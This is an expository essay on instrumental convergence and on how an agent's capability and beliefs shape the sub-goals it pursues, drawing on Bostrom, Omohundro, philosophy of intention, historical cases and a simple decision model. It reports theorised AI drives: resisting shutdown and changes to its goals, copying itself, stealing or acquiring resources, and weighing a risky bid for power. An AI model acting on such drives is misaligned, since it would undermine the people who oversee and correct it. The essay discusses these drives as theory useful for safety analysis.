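# How an agent's capability affects which sub-goals it pursues

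## Final goals, sub-goals and capability

An agent that wants something for its own sake usually has to want other things as means to it, and the means it chooses depend on what it believes it can achieve. Suppose two neighbours both want chocolate. One picks up her car keys and drives to the supermarket. The other has just heard on the radio that an earthquake destroyed all the chocolate there, so he leaves his keys where they are and phones for a chocolate pizza. They have the same final goal, but pursue different sub-goals because only he knows that the supermarket has no chocolate. This example adapts one from the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, in which a single shopper hears the news and puts the keys back.

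Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems will tend to adopt the same few sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, almost regardless of their final goals. This prediction assumes that the systems can tell which sub-goals will work. A less capable system may judge this badly, and a more capable one may still be unable to carry out every plan it can think of. Either limitation would affect how accurate the prediction is.

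### The terms

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. A sub-goal is an aim it adopts as a means to a final goal; much of the literature calls it an instrumental goal or an instrumental value. Sub-goals form chains. The first neighbour wants her keys so that she can get into the car, and she wants to get into the car so that she can drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. If she learns that the supermarket has no chocolate, she loses her reason to pursue any of these sub-goals, but she still wants chocolate.

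In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have this skill without having good values or being rational in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. Bostrom takes an example from one of them, Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, since the man may still plan very well, and would then be highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do.

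An agent's capability is what it can bring about in its situation, given its intelligence, knowledge, skills, resources and access. Suppose two doctors who trained together and reason equally well each have a patient with pneumonia. Both know that penicillin would probably work. The first works in a city hospital that has penicillin, while the second is on a ship that has run out and is ten days from port. An infeasible sub-goal is one that an agent has no realistic chance of achieving in its situation, whatever it believes. Giving penicillin is infeasible for the ship's doctor, so her sensible sub-goals are to keep the patient breathing and to get the captain to turn for land. If she had a crate of penicillin, giving it would become feasible without any change in her intelligence.

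The neighbours also differ slightly in capability, because one knows something the other doesn't. The one who drove to the supermarket reasons no worse than the other, but she didn't have the radio on. So an agent may pursue an infeasible sub-goal because it reasons badly, or because it reasons well from poor information.

Writers distinguish intelligence from capability in different ways. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", and his test is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. This suits his purpose, but because his usage already includes success, it makes it nearly true by definition that more intelligent agents achieve more. Bostrom's narrower usage leaves open how far good reasoning determines what an agent can get done, and the ship's doctor is one case where good reasoning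 isn't enough to determine that.

### Two theses about intelligent agents

Bostrom's paper defends two claims. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". An extremely intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating more decimals of pi. Bostrom's reason is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. The thesis concerns logical possibility, and he adds that it does not make it easy in practice to give a machine the goal one wants.

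The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. His narrower claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any other final goal.

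Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is his reason for thinking that a machine's behaviour can be partly predicted even when its goals are unknown. The thesis holds that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains the appeal of the idea, which is that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its sub-goals by predicting that it will be minimally rational about means.

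The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was a forerunner of Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that goal-seeking systems would try to model their own workings and improve themselves. Self-improving systems would then clarify their goals, write them down as a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) and guard that function against tampering. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

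In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) makes the case with a chess-playing robot. A robot that values only chess will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. For similar reasons, it will try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. It will do all this without anyone building in a fear of death. The robot must be able to work all this out, though, and one that doesn't know it has an off-switch has no reason to defend it. Omohundro acknowledges this requirement. He is speaking of "sufficiently powerful" systems, and he expects a system to see the need for clear goals only if it has at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

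Bostrom accepts the underlying idea and dislikes the word. "Drive" suggests an inner tug of the kind that people feel and sometimes resist, whereas nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, which is nonetheless a fairly convergent sub-goal for people in modern societies. His own list has five entries, most of which come with conditions attached:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can act for its goal later, so it has reason to survive even if it places no value on survival as such.
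- Goal-content integrity: an agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to go on serving them, so it has reason to resist changes to them. Exceptions include an agent that takes on a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. It also costs time and effort, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain.
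- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values, provided that the gain exceeds the cost of obtaining it and learning to use it.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project, at least for an agent with the technology to use them.

Even in Bostrom's original paper, whether gathering resources makes sense depends on what the agent can do. Bostrom mainly has in mind a superintelligence, an agent whose reasoning far exceeds any human's, and he pictures it spreading through space with self-replicating probes that take few resources to launch. He adds that agents without such an easy way to expand may often find it "not cost-effective" to put anything into acquiring more resources.

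The list has no separate entry for power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that later writers, including Joe Carlsmith and Alexander Turner, added it.

### Why orthogonality does not settle the matter

The orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence has no connection to its final goals. It does not cover sub-goals. Armstrong explicitly excludes them, calling them "merely tools", and notes that an AI which was accumulating power would stop if it found a better way of achieving its goals. Bostrom also treats sub-goals differently, arguing that an intelligent agent has reason to keep its final goals fixed but will routinely want to change its sub-goals in light of new information.

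*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses a small calculation to show where the difference between final goals and sub-goals comes from. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given that action. This gives 0.9 for administering the drug and 0.3 for withholding it. Utilities are assigned only to her living or dying, so the wish to administer penicillin comes entirely from the probabilities, which represent his beliefs about what each action leads to. If he had the two probabilities reversed, he would love his sister just as much but would try to keep the drug away from her.

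An agent's final goals can thus stay fixed while its sub-goals change with its beliefs. Intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, helps the agent form correct beliefs about what leads to what. An agent with excellent means-ends reasoning cannot have just any set of sub-goals, because choosing sub-goals well is a large part of such reasoning.

Bostrom writes that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental values it faces, which is why he concentrates on superintelligence. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, offers a comparison from chess, where two very strong engines are more likely to solve a given problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose individual quirks may lead them to odd solutions. The article adds that a program must understand that it is a program, and that it tends to achieve more when it runs on more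 resources, before it will see more computing power as worth having.

An agent can also acquire a convergent sub-goal without explicit reasoning. The wiki article describes a possible case in which programmers keep adding computing power to a system, the system starts to achieve its goals better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement. The system could come to act as if it sought computing power without having worked out why. The link between intelligence and sub-goals is therefore looser in trained systems than in an ideal planner. Even a planner will often use sub-goals as shortcuts, which work well only as long as it notices when a sub-goal no longer serves the final goal. According to the penicillin essay, people are rather good at noticing this in their daily plans, so few of them drive to a shop they know is empty.

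### Three questions about a sub-goal

Bostrom's convergence thesis contains an inference: certain things would be useful to have, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow argues that this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire might well help him to pursue his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, "to say nothing about the probability of failure". Two considerations are at work in that sentence. One is what the attempt costs, and the other is whether it would come off. Keeping them apart yields three questions to ask about any sub-goal:

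1. Would it help the agent's final goal if the agent achieved it?
2. Can this agent achieve it, in its situation?
3. Will the agent pursue it?

Something can help an agent achieve its goals without the agent pursuing it. A billion dollars would help Gallow, but he does not try to make it, and he would probably fail if he did. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a case in which ability is not the obstacle. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He therefore splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Most objections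 to convergence concern the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit.

Neither Gallow nor Thorstad offers a separate thesis about ability. Gallow lists it among the things a rational agent has to weigh, and Thorstad's example sets it aside by stipulation. Yet capability affects the choice of sub-goals most directly through the agent's ability to achieve them, and an agent can be wrong about that ability. The ship's doctor knows that she has no penicillin, so she does not waste an hour searching the stores. The first neighbour does not know about the earthquake, so she drives to the supermarket. In both cases the sub-goal would help but cannot be achieved, and the doctor drops it while the neighbour pursues it only because they have different beliefs about their chances.

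An agent can also mistakenly reject a sub-goal that would have worked. If the radio report had been false, the second neighbour would have stayed at home with his pizza even though the supermarket's shelves were full.

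## Whether an agent can pursue an aim it cannot achieve

The neighbour who drove to the empty supermarket had missed a news report, and she would realise her mistake as soon as she saw the shelves. Many infeasible aims are harder to recognise. An agent can reason well at every step and still spend years on one, because it doesn't know the fact that makes the aim impossible, or because nobody knows that fact yet.

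### Ways in which an aim can be infeasible

Some aims are logically impossible. Nobody can find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add one, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Other aims involve no contradiction but conflict with the laws of physics. People have drawn many machines meant to do useful work forever without a source of energy, but conservation of energy rules them all out.

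In most everyday cases, whether an aim is achievable depends on who is pursuing it. A man who has never learnt to swim can't swim the English Channel, though many other people have. It can also depend on how much time he has. He might manage the crossing after two years of training, but not within a week.

An agent would have to learn different things to recognise each of these obstacles. It could in principle work out by reasoning alone that there is no largest prime. Reasoning alone would never establish that energy is conserved, which physicists learned from experiments, and the man has to get into the water to learn how well he swims. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense helps an agent recognise all of these obstacles, but it could be enough by itself only when the obstacle is logical.

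### Whether intending something requires believing it possible

According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, philosophers widely hold that a person can't intend something without having some belief about it, but they disagree about which belief. Donald Davidson (1978), in *Intending*, required only that the person not believe the action is impossible. He took an intention to be an unconditional judgement that an action of a certain sort is desirable, given everything the person believes about how things are and will be. Someone who believes such an action is impossible can't make that judgement, so at most she has a wish.

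H. P. Grice, in a 1971 lecture, defended a much stronger condition. He imagined a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday and then adds that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. His friend complains that he should have said he intended to go if he wasn't in prison. Grice concluded that, strictly speaking, people intend only what they are sure they will do. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes Grice's view as one on which an intention combines willing an action with believing that one will perform it as a result. (Grice himself wrote of "acceptance" rather than belief, as *Uncertainty and Intention* points out.)

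Davidson's best-known counterexample is a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants ten legible carbon copies, but who has no confidence that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson argues that if it is, the man is making ten copies intentionally despite his doubts. And if he can doubt that he is now doing what he intends, he can surely doubt that he will do what he intends tomorrow. Davidson also rejects the friend's correction in the concert example. The man might miss the concert because he is in prison, because he changes his mind, or because something else prevents him. If he added every such condition, he would be saying little more than that he intends to go if nothing stops him.

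The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes several replies to the carbon-copy case from Grice's side. One is that the man intends only to try, though critics then ask whether he has done what he intended if he tries and fails. Another is that belief comes in degrees, so forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act, but not certain. A third is that the man does know he is making ten copies, in the sense that he can be in the middle of the job without knowing whether it will come out right at the first attempt.

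Bratman thinks the strong condition is doubtful and that rational agents need to meet only a weaker one. His example is a cyclist who plans to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bike. The cyclist believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't, yet he still intends to. Bratman requires that a person's intentions fit together into one plan that could succeed if the person's beliefs were true. His reason is that people form intentions largely to coordinate what they do over time, and a plan is of little use for this if they already believe they can't carry it out. On this view, intending something you believe won't happen is irrational but not impossible.

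Bratman also shows that it can make sense to try for something without intending it. He imagines an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and gets a reward for hitting the target in either. The player knows the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. Intending to hit each target would be irrational, because he knows he can't hit both. But he isn't confident of hitting either one, so trying for each is the sensible strategy.

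All these conditions concern what the agent believes, so an agent that doesn't know its aim is impossible can meet any of them. Davidson describes a traveller who boards a plane marked "London" in order to fly to England, when the plane is going to London, Ontario. His false belief explains why he got on. He also meets Grice's strict condition, which the man with the carbon paper does not, because he is sure of reaching England and the other man isn't sure of making ten copies. An agent with a hopeless plan can therefore pass the strict test if it is confident enough, while an agent with a fairly promising plan can fail because it is realistic about its chances.

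Grice thought that deciding to do something does not by itself entitle people to believe they will do it. If it did, he said, decision would be a case of "licensed wishful thinking". In his view, people infer what they will do from what they want and what they believe about their own abilities. An agent with false beliefs about its abilities can therefore make this inference correctly and still intend something it has no chance of doing.

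### Hobbes and the circle

To square a circle is to construct a square with exactly the same area as the circle, using only a straightedge and compass and a finite number of steps. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes published an attempt in *De Corpore* in 1655 and kept producing new ones into the 1670s. John Wallis, the professor of geometry at Oxford, spent much of that time refuting him. Neither man could have proved that the task was impossible, which Ferdinand von Lindemann did in 1882.

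The proof depends on which lengths the two tools can produce. Starting from a length of 1, they can produce only lengths that can be calculated from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such number is algebraic, meaning it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so a square of the same area would need sides of length √π. If √π were algebraic, π would be too. Lindemann showed that raising e to any algebraic power other than zero never gives an algebraic result. But e raised to the power iπ is −1, which is algebraic. So iπ can't be algebraic, and since i is algebraic, π can't be either.

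Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is logically impossible, but nobody knew that at the time. James Gregory published an attempted proof of impossibility in 1667, and Christiaan Huygens, one of the best mathematicians in Europe, found it unconvincing. Hobbes did, however, lack the skill to see that his individual constructions failed. By 1655 mathematicians had calculated π to 35 decimal places, so anyone with enough skill could work out the value that a construction implied and see that it was at best an approximation. Wallis did this sort of checking, but Hobbes was unwilling to accept correction and replied that his critics had no business using algebra to settle questions in geometry. Wallis's greater skill let him reject each of Hobbes's plans long before anyone could show that the aim was impossible.

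After 1882, anyone who looked could find out that squaring the circle is impossible. In 1897 the lower house of the Indiana legislature still voted 67 to 0 for a bill based on a claim by a local physician, Edward Goodwin, to have done it. The state senate shelved the bill after a mathematics professor who happened to be visiting spoke to some of the senators. Goodwin and the representatives had the same aim as Hobbes, but they could have learned that it was impossible by asking a mathematician.

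### Newton and the furnace

Isaac Newton practised alchemy for some 25 years from the late 1660s and left around a million words of notes on it. Among other things, he hoped to turn other metals into gold. An atom is gold because it has 79 protons in its nucleus, and the heat and acids of a seventeenth-century laboratory don't alter nuclei. Physicists have since made minute amounts of gold from other elements in reactors and particle accelerators, so Newton's aim was physically possible, but he couldn't have achieved it with the equipment he had.

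It is hard to argue that Newton was not intelligent enough to see that he could not make gold. Given what he knew, transmutation was reasonable to expect. Many natural philosophers of the time thought that all substances consisted of the same basic matter in different arrangements, so making gold would be a matter of rearranging it. Newton included a version of this idea in the first edition of the *Principia* in 1687, as a hypothesis that any body can be transformed into a body of any other kind. Antoine Lavoisier published his list of chemical elements about a century later, and Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus more than two centuries later.

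Newton did have some evidence, since alchemists had been trying for centuries without any success that others could reliably repeat. He seems to have felt the difficulty, because he told John Locke in a 1692 letter that he had never been able to answer one argument against multiplying gold. Perhaps, like the man with the carbon paper, he was doubtful but not yet convinced that it was hopeless. Whether a small chance justified the effort would also depend on what success was worth and what he had to give up to make the attempts.

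Newton's case is therefore hard to explain for anyone who thinks that intelligence alone keeps an agent from pursuing infeasible aims. A mind far beyond Newton's might have learned more from the record of failure, or designed an experiment that settled the matter sooner, but that experiment would have worked by supplying evidence Newton didn't have. A far less gifted chemistry student today can quickly rule out his method because of what other people have discovered since.

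### The claim and two complications

These cases support the fairly modest claim that a less capable agent can pursue a sub-goal that a more capable agent with the same final goal would reject as infeasible. This doesn't imply that less capable agents usually do so. The final goal has to be the same because otherwise the more capable agent might reject the sub-goal simply because it doesn't care about what the sub-goal leads to. The claim is about capability rather than intelligence, and capability includes knowledge, so the chemistry student is more capable than Newton in the relevant respect. Newton and the student are a counterexample to any general rule that the more intelligent agent is the one who sees that an aim is hopeless.

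A sub-goal can be infeasible for one agent but feasible for another. An experienced Channel swimmer would reject the crossing as a plan for the man who can't swim, though she might attempt it herself. So when an obstacle depends on the agent, the more capable agent has to judge the sub-goal from the less capable one's position. This makes no difference for squaring the circle, since nobody can do it.

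Very simple agents pursue few infeasible sub-goals, so greater capability does not always reduce these mistakes, although the claim might suggest that it does. Bostrom points out that a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated final goal, and that a goal may have to connect with the way the system makes decisions. Both points apply to sub-goals too. A thermostat, for example, cannot pursue perpetual motion. Humphrey Newton, who was Isaac Newton's assistant in the 1680s and kept the furnaces burning, later recalled that he could never work out what his employer was aiming at, though he suspected that it was beyond human power. He could hardly have made Newton's mistake himself, and his suspicion was closer to the truth than Newton's hopes were, though he had much less to base it on.

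Capable agents still make mistakes, because new abilities let them conceive of new aims before they know which of these will work. Newton, for example, could not have pursued alchemy as he did without reading widely in the chemistry of his time. An agent's abilities may also be uneven. Bostrom allows that even a superintelligent agent might not be fully rational about means in every domain. A reader commenting on the essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* imagines an AI that has mastered every part of manufacturing paperclips but overestimates how well it can train other, less adaptable systems to do the work. The reader has the impression, not based on measurement, that very capable models already manage their subordinate agents badly. The example shows how an agent could plan every technical step correctly and still fail because it misjudged one of its own skills. As an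 agent becomes more capable, the number of infeasible sub-goals it pursues may therefore rise before it falls, and these cases give no reason to think that the number ever reaches zero.

### Sub-goals that outlive their reasons

An agent that wants something purely as a means has no reason to keep pursuing it after learning that it can't get it, but it may do so anyway. Bratman's later work treats intentions as plans that people are disposed to keep without reconsidering. According to the Stanford entry, this lets people make decisions in advance for moments when they won't be able to think clearly, and coordinate with other people and with their own future selves. The drawback is that people may keep a plan after learning something that defeats it, unless the news also prompts them to reconsider. Habits need even less thought. Bratman's cyclist rides past the bookshop when he means to stop.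 If he had stopped there every week for years, he might also stop there the week after it closed, even though he knew it had closed.

A means can also turn into something that the agent wants for its own sake. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that selection generally makes means "harden into ends". The human taste for sweet things, for example, helped our ancestors get enough calories, and people now enjoy cake even when they have had far too many. The essay goes much further and predicts that selection will favour intelligence above all other ends, since intelligence improves every other means. It supports this prediction mostly by analogy with evolution. One commenter objects that ants have been enormously successful by being well adapted to their surroundings. The essay also concedes that an agent can do science and gather computing power without valuing either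 for its own sake. Its case that some means will become ends is stronger than its case that intelligence will be the most favoured end.

Suppose a man starts collecting a set of rare stamps as an investment and gradually comes to want the complete set for its own sake. When the market collapses, a collector who had only ever wanted the money would sell, but he carries on because he no longer cares about the money. Then he reads that the only surviving copy of the last stamp has burned. If Davidson is right, he can't go on intending to complete the set once he believes this, but he can go on wanting to. He might settle for a good photograph of the missing stamp. Or he might start to doubt the report and chase rumours of a second copy, much as some people have doubted Lindemann's proof that the circle can't be squared.

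### Whether beliefs and values come apart

This account assumes that one can say what an agent believes, what it wants, and which of its wants are means to others. Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis", whose name is a play on "orthogonal", challenges that assumption. It holds that intelligence influences an agent's values without fully determining them. As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* explains the thesis, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by the improvement. One reason is that an agent has to frame its goals in terms of the things it thinks exist. When it learns more, its view of what exists changes, and its goals may have to change too.

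Suppose an alchemist wants to extract the special "mercury" that he believes all metals contain. When he learns modern chemistry, he finds out that no such substance exists, which is a stranger discovery than finding that he can't extract it. He now has to decide what he really wanted, and facts about means and ends may not be enough to answer that.

People who keep beliefs and values separate would say that he wanted the mercury for the sake of something else, such as wealth or an understanding of matter. On this view, his final goal hasn't changed, and he has dropped a sub-goal as any agent might. Bostrom supports the separation with David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without some desire. He adds that the orthogonality thesis would hold even if Hume were wrong, because an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produced. The thesis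 is also about which agents could exist, so showing that human beliefs and values aren't separate would not refute it. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that the agents he describes could exist and disputes only whether realistic training and competition would produce them.

The reply works well if the alchemist has a deeper goal he can use to choose a new aim. It works less well if he has come to want the mercury for its own sake, as the collector did with his stamps, because he then has no deeper goal to guide that choice.

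Taylor's thesis also affects comparisons between more and less capable agents, because the agents being compared must have the same final goal. If goals shift as understanding grows, two agents of very different capability may never share exactly the same goal. For many goals the mismatch is small enough to ignore. Newton and a modern chemist would give very different accounts of what gold is, but they would mostly agree about which lumps of metal were gold, and so about whether the furnace had produced any.

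## How beliefs about success decide which sub-goals are chosen

A simple model shows when a doubtful aim, such as Newton's hope of making gold, is worth pursuing. An agent with one final goal is deciding whether to attempt one sub-goal, and three numbers matter:

- p is the chance that the agent achieves the sub-goal if it tries.
- g is what achieving the sub-goal would add to the chance of the final goal.
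- c is what the attempt takes away from the chance of the final goal, whether or not it succeeds.

On average, an attempt adds p × g and takes away c, so it is worth making when p × g > c, or equivalently when p > c/g. We call c/g the success threshold, the chance of success above which the attempt is worth making. Attempts with a small c and a large g have low thresholds. The agent doesn't know the true value of p, so it has to compare its own estimate with the threshold.

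### Three doctors

Suppose a ship's doctor has a patient with pneumonia who has a 0.30 chance of living if she stays and nurses him. There might be penicillin in the hold. Finding it would raise his chance by 0.50, but leaving him alone for the hour it takes to search would lower it by 0.05. She should search if her chance of finding the drug is more than 0.05/0.50, or 0.10.

Three doctors, A, B and C, face this decision on different ships. A's true chance of finding penicillin in the hold is 0.01, but she puts it at 0.40 because her last ship carried plenty. She searches because she expects this to raise her patient's chance from 0.30 to 0.45 (0.30 − 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.50), but it actually lowers it to 0.255. B is on an identical ship, but she has read the cargo list and knows her chance of finding penicillin is 0.01, so she stays with her patient. C's ship is carrying supplies to a hospital.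 She knows her chance of finding penicillin is 0.60, so she searches and raises her patient's chance to 0.55.

| Agent | True p | Believed p | Decision | Chance of the final goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.40 | Tries | 0.255 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | Abstains | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tries | 0.55 |

B is more capable than A because she knows more, and C is more capable than B because she has more resources. Yet A and C search and B doesn't. So greater capability need not make an agent steadily more or less likely to pursue a sub-goal. Someone who watched only A and C might conclude that capability makes no difference to whether doctors search, and would miss that A's search leaves her patient worse off.

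A reasons correctly from her estimate to her decision, since she would be right to go if she really had a 0.40 chance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut report a similar pattern in AI language models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

A wrong estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the truth. C would still search if she put her chance at 0.95. If she put it at 0.05, she would not search and would give up an improvement of 0.25, which is over five times what A loses by searching. An agent that tries when it shouldn't can lose at most c (0.05 here), while one that holds back when it should try can lose up to g − c (0.45 here). Overconfidence is therefore the less harmful mistake when the threshold is low, and the more harmful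 one when c is nearly as large as g.

### Other ways to choose badly

An agent can misjudge how likely it is to succeed at a sub-goal. Only this error leads it to pursue something it has no realistic chance of achieving, though other errors can look the same to an observer.

An agent can correctly estimate its chance of success but misjudge what success would achieve. Suppose C's patient has viral pneumonia, which penicillin does not treat. Finding the drug would add only 0.02 to the patient's chance, because it might prevent a second infection. C still has a 0.60 chance of finding it, but the search now lowers the patient's chance to 0.262.

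The doctor can also misjudge how much leaving the patient alone would harm him. If she has a 0.30 chance of finding the drug, she would expect the search to raise his chance by 0.15 and the hour alone to lower it by 0.05. But if he is frailer than she thinks and the hour alone would lower it by 0.20, searching reduces his chance from 0.30 to 0.25.

Finally, an agent can get all three numbers right for every option it considers and still overlook a better one. Suppose another ship is nearby, and radioing it would give C a 0.90 chance of getting penicillin, with the same drawbacks as searching the hold. That would bring her patient's chances to 0.70, but she doesn't think of it, so she searches the hold and they stay at 0.55. If she did think of the radio and had time for only one of the two, searching the hold would need a 0.90 chance of success to be as good. A more capable agent may therefore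 drop a sub-goal that it could well achieve because it has a better option. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion about companies, that the more successful a firm already is, the higher it should set its threshold for accepting an innovation.

### Finding out before trying

A could have asked the purser what was in the hold. Suppose asking takes a few minutes and lowers the patient's chance by 0.005, and she learns that her true chance is 0.01. She then stays, and the patient's chance is 0.295. That is slightly worse than B's 0.30, because B already knew, but much better than 0.255.

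Whether A would bother to ask depends on how sure she is of her estimate. If she is certain that her chance is exactly 0.40, no answer could change her plans, so asking seems a waste of time. But she might have arrived at 0.40 by thinking it equally likely that the hold is well stocked, which would make her chance 0.79, and that it is nearly empty, which would make it 0.01. Asking would save her 0.045 if the hold is nearly empty, so she expects to gain 0.0225 from the answer and lose only 0.005 by asking. Asking the purser is worthwhile whenever she puts the chance of a nearly empty hold above one in nine. A test with a small downside can thus protect an agent with poor estimates, provided the agent has some idea that its estimates might be poor.

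The agent also has to act on the answer. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* reports that after independent inventors received highly diagnostic advice to stop work on their projects, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice, and inventors who had spent more before it also spent more afterwards. Since c covers only the cost of the next attempt, past spending gives no reason to continue. Some inventors may have had good reasons to ignore the advice, but it is hard to defend the effect of past spending in this way.

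Newton had nobody to ask whether he could succeed. An agent can test some aims only by attempting them, either in full or on a smaller scale, and a failed small attempt may be weak evidence that a larger one would fail.

### Long shots

It can be rational to attempt something that will probably fail. Suppose A can send a steward to search the hold while she stays with her patient. Briefing him takes a minute instead of the hour she would spend searching, and it lowers the patient's chance by only 0.002. The threshold falls to 0.004. Her true chance of success is still 0.01, so the search is now worthwhile, though it raises the patient's chance only very slightly, to 0.303.

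Whether a long shot is worth trying also depends on what the agent stands to lose. If the patient were certain to die without penicillin, leaving him alone for an hour could not reduce his chance of survival, so even B, who knows that her chance of finding some is 0.01, should go and look. Two agents with the same abilities and the same accurate beliefs can therefore differ over a long shot because one has decent prospects without it and the other has none. The same reasoning determines how likely a risky bid for power must be to succeed before it is worth attempting, though an agent that fails can lose far more than an hour.

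An infeasible sub-goal, by contrast, has a chance of success that is zero or so close to zero that hardly any attempt would be worthwhile. Hobbes had no chance of squaring the circle, so no reward for success could have justified even an afternoon's work on it, unless he enjoyed the work. It is unclear whether a sub-goal with a chance like 0.01 counts as infeasible, but this doesn't affect the model's predictions, which depend only on how p compares with c/g.

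One failure isn't enough to tell whether an agent was deluded about its chances or knowingly took a long shot. An agent that makes ten independent attempts and gives each a 0.05 chance of success should expect to fail at all ten about 60% of the time. An agent that gives each a 0.40 chance should expect that only about 0.6% of the time. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence that the second agent is badly calibrated, but almost no evidence about whether the first one is.

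### Picking the plan that looks best

So far each doctor has had one plan to assess. An agent that can think of many plans has another problem, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed. If an agent estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

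Suppose two plans are equally good, and an agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time. An agent that picks the plan with the higher estimate is 10 points too optimistic in those cases and 10 points too pessimistic in the rest. On average, it is 5 points too optimistic, even though neither estimate is biased, because picking the higher estimate favors overestimates.

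Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short general proof. The plan that looks best has an estimate at least as high as that of the plan that really is best, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the really best plan's estimate does. Because the estimates are unbiased, that excess averages zero for the really best plan, so it averages zero or more for the chosen plan.

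The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. Suppose all the options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. Smith and Winkler calculate that the chosen option is overestimated by an average of 0.85s with three options and 1.54s with ten. With 100 options, the average is 2.51s. Each number is the average of the largest of n errors, which equals s times the integral of x · n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ · f(x) over all x, where f is the standard normal density and F(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x.

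Equal true values are close to the worst case, because the agent then has no better option to find. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations. When they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which fixed an error in their simulation. The original paper gave an overestimate of 0.22 for options one standard deviation apart, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly with distance between the options than they first thought.

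### What this does to the threshold

A 2026 post by a statistician, *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse doesn't mean the agent has chosen badly. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, and the agent's only mistake is to expect too much from it. That is true if the agent has to pick one of the options. But an agent deciding whether to pursue a sub-goal can also do nothing, and an inflated estimate can lead it to pursue the sub-goal when doing nothing would have been better.

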